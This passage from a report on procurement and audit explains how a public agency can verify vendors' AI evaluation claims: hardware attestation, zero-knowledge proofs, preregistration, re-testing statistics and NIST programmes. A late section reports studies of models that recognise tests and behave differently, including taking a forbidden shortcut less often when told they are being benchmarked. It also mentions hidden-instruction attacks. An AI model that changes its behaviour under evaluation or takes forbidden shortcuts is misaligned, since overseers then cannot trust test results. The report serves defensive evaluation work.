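5. When the model goes into service, it runs in another sealed area, which refuses to start if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer then comes with a signature linking it to the tested model.

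The fifth step would give the agency a check on every answer claimants receive, which is what it most needs. It would also keep the test questions hidden from the developer, which would protect the sixth independence assumption.

In the prototype, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, and the sealed area roughly doubled the cost. At the prototype's speed, writing 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the total overhead to about five times. But frontier models are much too large for one chip, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that secure graphics chips couldn't yet work together on one model.

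A small Llama model, compressed to save memory, scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on ordinary hardware. Compression caused part of the gap. The signing system can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another, but that doesn't prove the two behave alike. If the reseller serves the full model, a signed score for the compressed copy isn't quite the result the buyer needs.

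The agency also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. The prototype used Amazon's technology, and Amazon also sells access to other companies' models. An agency that bought its model through Amazon would still be relying on the reseller's own signature. It could reduce this risk by having the test repeated on another company's hardware.

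### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer use mathematics, in place of trusted hardware, to prove that a model produced a particular result without revealing the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to test scores. The developer converts the model into a list of arithmetic operations, runs the test, and produces a proof for each answer, with a hash of the model's weights included in the proof. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from the same weights.

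Random challenges would suit the agency. If the reseller used a substitute for 10% of answers, 30 random challenges would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of the substitute's answers, for which the reseller could not produce a valid proof.

The proofs take too much computing for anyone to use them on frontier models yet. South and colleagues needed a separate proof for every token a language model wrote, and the model they tested was a small one built to resemble GPT-2 from 2019. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that producing a proof still takes far more computing than running the model.

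*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this faster and changes the order of events. The developer first commits to its model by publishing a code that it can't later match to different weights. The auditor then chooses the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them first.

For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, and checking it took less than half a second. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours. However, Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately instead of running a complete test. The method also uses a rounded copy of the weights. It suits scores that a formula can calculate, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, but it can't judge whether a long conversation about housing support was helpful.

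### What signatures and proofs can't show

These methods can show which test someone ran on which model, but not whether the test was good. Suppose the 1,000 hidden instructions in the developer's test were all versions of the same sentence. A signature, a sealed processor and a zero-knowledge proof could each confirm that 40 of them succeeded, yet an attacker might still succeed on the first try with a different sentence. Someone who understands attacks has to read the letters used in the test to judge its quality.

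These methods also cannot show that the developer published every run, because it could get a valid signature for each one and publish only the best. A public log helps only if every run has to go into it, and even then the developer could practise first on an ordinary computer, where runs are not logged.

#### Registering tests in advance

Registering a test before running it is a partial remedy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this best practice. In its version, testers write, review and approve the planned experiments, along with drafts of the report, before they start work on the model. For a purchase, it could work like this:

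1. The tester files a plan with the agency or a public registry. The plan names the model version, the test set, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score that counts as a pass.
2. The registry dates the plan and locks it.
3. The tester reports every planned run, including those that crashed, and explains any change.
4. The agency compares the report with the plan and counts any unexplained missing run as a failure.

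This would stop a tester from changing the pass mark after seeing the score, and would let everyone see when a registered test has no result.

Registering a test plan doesn't prevent secret practice runs before the plan is filed. Registration works much better when the tester keeps the questions secret and chooses them after the developer has committed to a version, as in the procedure from Liang and colleagues. The developer can't practise on those questions, though it can still practise on similar ones.

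Testers can adjust a test as they go and still report an honest score if they hold some questions back. Some testers say they need to make such adjustments, for instance because the model misunderstands the instructions. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments, keeping the rest for the final score, and recording every setting tried. Only the final part needs strict registration. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. For a chatbot that answers 87% of questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 4 with 250.

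Reuel and colleagues leave these advance commitments out of their reporting format and expect separate registries to hold them. An agency would therefore need a link from each result to its registered plan.

### When a result expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make a correct audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

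It makes more sense to link each result to the parts of the system that affect it than to void every result whenever the system changes. Suppliers make small changes all the time, so under the second rule the agency would almost never have a valid result.

| Change | Results that should lapse | How the agency could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller switches to a new model version | All results for the model and the chatbot | A new version name or hash; a comparison with saved answers |
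| The reseller lowers precision or accepts less text | Accuracy results, and safety results until someone checks them | A comparison with saved answers; a question that depends on the last page of a long document |
| The integrator changes the instructions, filters or tools | Results for the finished chatbot, but not for the model alone | A changed bill of materials or hash |
| The agency changes its benefits rules | Accuracy results for those benefits | The agency made the change |
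| Claimants start to ask different questions | The overall accuracy score | A regular sample of real questions |
| The test questions leak | Scores of models trained after the leak | Marker text in the model's answers; much lower scores on new questions |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Security results | Security alerts |

The tester should write these conditions into the record before anyone knows what the next update will contain. If the integrator decides afterwards whether an update matters, it has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't, because a lapsed result means paying for another test.

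An agency can't rely on suppliers to report every change. GSA's seven-day notice period, for example, starts only when the contractor identifies the change. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest, including how a model's interface behaves.

If the agency saved the system's answers on the day of the original test, it could run the two-sample test every week for less than $52 a year at the 2024 price. If it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, an unchanged system would set off two or three alarms a year, and staff would soon start to ignore them. With a 0.5% risk, there would be about one false alarm every four years. The test would miss more small changes at this stricter limit, so the agency should repeat any borderline result before dismissing it.

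A new attack can make an old security result worthless without any change to the chatbot, so comparing answers would not reveal the problem. The agency needs a named person who reads security alerts, knows which results depend on which assumptions, and has the authority to stop the chatbot from accepting uploaded letters until someone has tested it against the new attack.

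## How much re-testing does a buyer need to do?

Signed records can tie a test result to the right system, but they can't show that the result is accurate. A buyer can usually check the result by repeating a small part of the test. Rerunning a few hundred cases will expose a badly inflated score, but it is very unlikely to find a fault that occurs once in ten thousand conversations.

### Checking a score with 200 new cases

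Suppose the integrator claims that its chatbot refuses 95% of the requests it should refuse, such as a request for another claimant's address. The agency writes 200 requests of its own and sends them to the finished chatbot, which correctly refuses 182, or 91%.

If the claim were true, the agency should have seen about 10 failures, and it saw 18. To find the chance of a result at least this bad, add up the chances of 18 failures, 19 failures and so on:

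P(18 or more failures) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200 − k), for k from 18 to 200, ≈ 0.012

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from 200. The answer is about 1 in 80, so the agency has good reason to doubt the 95% figure. The true rate for requests like these is probably between 86% and 94%.

This doesn't prove that the integrator lied, since it may have used easier requests or tested an earlier version. The agency can narrow down the cause by asking for the integrator's requests and running some of them on the delivered chatbot. If the chatbot refuses about 95% of those, the integrator's test was too easy. If it doesn't, either the original result was wrong or the system has changed since.

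A much smaller sample would have provided little evidence. In a test of 50 requests, a chatbot with a true rate of 95% would correctly refuse 45 or fewer about one time in ten. Even with 200 requests, the agency could miss an exaggeration of this size. If it decides beforehand to reject the claim at 16 or more failures, a chatbot with a true rate of 91% will still pass more than a quarter of the time.

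### Repeating the tester's own cases

The agency can use new questions to check whether a claim holds up outside the vendor's test. It can also run a back-check, like those in Gujarat, to see whether the tester reported its own cases correctly, but this requires the tester's answer-by-answer results, not just the total.

Language models vary from run to run, so some answers will change even if everyone was honest. Suppose the tester's own repeat runs agree on 96% of questions. If the agency repeats 100 questions, it should expect about four answers to differ. Twelve or more would differ by chance less than once in 1,000 such checks.

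The direction of the changes also matters. If the system has not changed and the marking was honest, about as many answers should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If 11 of 12 changes are from right to wrong, the agency should ask for the tester's original files.

### No failures in 300 tries

Some failures are serious enough that the buyer wants to see none. Suppose the agency tries 300 times to make the chatbot reveal someone's personal data, and the chatbot never does. A chatbot that leaked data in 1% of such attempts would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). So at the usual 95% confidence, the agency can only rule out failure rates above about 1%.

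A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible | Failures that rate would mean in 100,000 similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The shortcut works only if the trials are separate and resemble actual use. For example, testing 300 rewordings of one attack is closer to running one trial than 300.

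### Which results to re-check

A large bid may contain dozens of test results, and a small agency can't repeat them all. Suppose there are 50, and five are false. If the agency picks 10 at random, the chance of missing all five is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) = 0.31

Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results, five of them false, and a buyer picks 10 at random to re-test. The buyer has about a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. That chance would be 42% if the buyer picked five and 93% if it picked 20. If only one of the 50 results is false, the chance of including it in a pick of 10 is 20%.

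These figures assume that a re-check always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, the 69% falls to 42%. A buyer would therefore need at least twenty sloppy re-checks to match ten careful ones.

The agency should randomly choose which results to re-test after the vendor has submitted everything, so that the vendor can't be careful with only those results. It also makes sense to re-test the two or three results that matter most to the purchase, even if they aren't drawn, because a false claim about the chatbot's advice on housing support does much more harm than one about its typing speed.

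### How penalties reduce the checking

An agency that can penalise false reporting doesn't have to check as often. A vendor that cares only about money has no reason to misreport if:

chance of a check × chance that the check exposes the falsehood × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose a false result saves the integrator $20,000 of work, and a re-check always exposes it. If the agency re-checks 20% of results, the integrator would lose money on average by misreporting whenever the penalty is above $100,000. With a penalty above $400,000, re-checking 5% would be enough.

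Contracts often rule out penalties that large. GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system at 25% of the affected order's value. If a similar cap applied to false results, an agency could recover at most $50,000 on a $200,000 order and would have to check 40% of results to get the same deterrent. Penalties also can't replace checks. In Gujarat, the threat of decertification had little effect on pollution auditors until somebody repeated their readings.

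Heavy penalties are dangerous for honest vendors, who sometimes fail a check by bad luck. A vendor with a true success rate of 95% would get 182 or fewer of 200 requests right in about 1 in 80 checks. If the agency repeats the check with 200 more requests before acting, the chance that this vendor does that badly both times is about 1 in 6,400.

It is also fairer to reserve the penalty for results the vendor can't reproduce on its own cases, because a vendor that accurately reported an easy test has misled the buyer less than one that made up its score. For an easy test, a lower price or a right to cancel may be enough.

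### Held-out tests and witnessed tests

A re-test is worth much less if its questions have leaked into the model's training data, so the buyer needs a held-out test, with questions the model has not seen in training. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls this leakage "train-test contamination".

The welfare agency is well placed to write its own test because it has years of real enquiries and caseworkers who know the right answers. It could remove the names from 600 enquiries, write model answers and use 200 of them in each round of testing. Every bidder should get the same 200 on the same day, because a bidder tested later might hear about the questions from one tested earlier.

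Running a test reveals its questions to whoever hosts the AI system, so the agency should use each set of questions for only one important decision. After that, it should use the set only to detect changes in the system.

Some tests need equipment or access that the agency doesn't have. The agency can instead use a witnessed test, in which the supplier runs the test on its own premises while someone from the agency watches. The witness should bring the questions, hand them over only when the test starts, and take a copy of the raw answers before anyone marks them. This makes it hard for the supplier to run the test repeatedly and report the best score. But the witness can't see which model is producing the answers, so the agency still needs one of the model-identity checks. The system may also perform better in the test than it does for claimants day to day, because the supplier's engineers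 have had weeks to prepare it.

### NIST's tests on blind data

Most agencies won't build a secure testing laboratory, but NIST has started to offer something like a shared one. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) runs models on data that their developers can't see. In the programme's 24 July road map, NIST (2026) calls itself a neutral third party that hosts the tests.

Organisations can take part as model providers or data providers. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will receive careful measurements of top models on that data without having to run the evaluation itself. A group of welfare agencies could in principle submit 1,000 benefits questions and receive scores for several models. NIST plans to publish each result with the model's name,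 the dataset, the measure and the margin of uncertainty.

The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tasks eventually, but in the first phase it will accept only a "very limited number" of new tests and models, favouring datasets that are easy to add and likely to have a large impact.

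Taking part in NIST's AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline. NIST also warns against expecting scores on its current tasks to carry over to new data or tasks, and says that a result is not an endorsement. Even a good AITE score on benefits questions would normally cover only the model, not the finished chatbot.

### What police could learn from NIST's face recognition tests

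The closest precedent for AITE is NIST's testing of face recognition, which it has run for decades. In 2019, NIST described these evaluations as "independent, free, open, and public". Its tests of face searches that year used 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people, a test that no police force could have assembled by itself.

NIST's face recognition tests let a police buyer compare many algorithms on the same photos. They also give unknown companies a chance. TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings for one-to-many searches, the kind that police run (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). Since October, newcomers have had to reach a minimum accuracy at deciding whether two photos show the same person before they can enter the one-to-many tests (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy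 threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

NIST's results also showed buyers that error rates can differ between demographic groups. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains that an algorithm's false positive rate is often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, although absolute differences are often below 1%.

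A police force couldn't tell from the rankings how well the software would work on the force's own pictures. NIST ran a separate test on video, where faces may be small, badly lit or turned away. Even the better algorithms identified people from about 60% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the footage, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*.

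The rankings also didn't cover what officers would do with a match. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* says that a search alone doesn't give police a positive identification. Yet police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested the wrong people because they treated possible matches as grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. A more accurate algorithm would have prevented some of these arrests, and officers could also have prevented some by checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

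#### A test of the version that police use

Britain's Home Office paid for a test of the facial recognition software that its police forces already had. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran the test. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), identifies the exact version of the Cognitec software in the Police National Database. NPL photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures.

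When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. A vendor could advertise that figure, but it doesn't measure how the software performs when the right person isn't in the database, because the software returned its best matches however weak they were.

NPL also tested the software with a threshold that a match has to exceed. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. At the stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the software found the right person only 91.9% of the time.

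Dividing three by 3,914 suggests a false match rate below 0.08% at that threshold, which is too optimistic because the searches used several photos of each volunteer. If photos of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is about 401, and the rate could be as high as 0.7%. Most of the photos were also clear and well posed, which police footage often isn't.

The Home Office was able to reuse photos that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test software from NEC. NPL (2025) used them to test Idemia's algorithm before its use in a new national matching service.

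### What a second test won't catch

A re-test can repeat the first test's mistakes. Suppose the developer trained its chatbot on thousands of benefits questions written in the tidy style of an official leaflet. If caseworkers wrote the agency's held-out questions in the same style, the chatbot may do much better on them than on a long message from a frightened tenant, even though the questions are new. The agency can check for this by rewriting 100 questions as claimants would phrase them, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and comparing the scores.

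#### AI graders

An agency's re-test can repeat the scoring errors in the integrator's original test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary of the international network's guidance, notes that a language model often does the scoring. If the integrator and the agency both use a grader that accepts confident but wrong answers about housing, their results will agree and both be wrong.

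People have to mark some of the answers themselves to find out whether an AI grader is accurate. Suppose the grader passes 870 of 1,000 answers, and caseworkers read 50 of those and reject three. About 6% of the passes are then probably wrong, which would lower the score from 87% to about 82%, unless the grader also failed some good answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with an AI monitor that looked for cheating during its tests. AISI compared the monitor's results with examples staff had found by hand, revised the monitor several times, and still treated its counts as a minimum.

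#### Models that recognise a test

The hardest problem is that a model may notice that it is being tested. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure is from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure covers one set of safety tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

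Some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These are quick results from a single test, and peralice calls them very tentative.

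Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose changed them in the other direction. Because tests can make a model look less safe as well as safer, a buyer can't correct for the problem by lowering every score by a few points.

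A second tester also doesn't help much if both tests are easy to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of the closed-source companies did best. The models had been asked to look for tests, so these figures measure what they can notice, which may be more than they usually notice.

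An agency's tester could use the tool published by Li and colleagues to find out how recognisable its questions are. More realistic tests also help. AISI built a simulated workplace for coding agents and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in an earlier set-up.

An evaluator is sometimes right to give no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. A buyer should treat a missing assessment as missing evidence and get that evidence some other way.

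### Who should do which tests

A small agency can do the 200-question check itself. If each question and its answer take ten minutes to write, and two caseworkers each spend five minutes marking the reply, the check takes about 67 hours, or nine working days. Those times are guesses, but even if the work takes three times as long, it costs far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lightest audit of a frontier developer. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method the agency could follow, which takes organisations through building their own tests in four stages.

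| Test | Who should run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the agency's own rules | The agency | Its caseworkers know the answers |
| Refusals, hidden instructions and leaks of personal data | Agencies together, or a central purchasing body | The same attacks work against many chatbots |
| Dangerous abilities and deception | A government institute or specialist tester | The tests need rare skills and deep access |
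| Performance on real enquiries, and what claimants do next | The agency, in live use | No earlier test includes real claimants |

Agencies can save a lot of work by sharing re-tests, provided that they coordinate. Suppose ten agencies buy the same chatbot with the same 50 test results, and each can re-check five. If they divide the list, they cover all 50. If each picks five at random, about 17 results will go unchecked. Agencies should also tell one another when a result fails a re-check, because the vendor may have given the same false result to the others. For the most important results, a second agency should repeat the check with its own questions and graders, so that the whole group doesn't rely on one agency's mistake.

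Agencies have to test some things in live use. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of models at work and attempts to make them misbehave, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each falls short. The welfare agency could begin with a trial in which caseworkers see the chatbot's answers but claimants don't. After launch, staff could mark 20 randomly chosen conversations a week, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each. After ten weeks the agency would have another sample of 200, made up of real people's questions.

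The buyer should check most closely the conversations in which the chatbot told someone they probably didn't qualify, because few of those errors will show up in complaints. A caseworker who rechecks 50 of these cases a month, and phones the claimants who should have applied, will find errors that the other tests miss and get some people the money they were owed.
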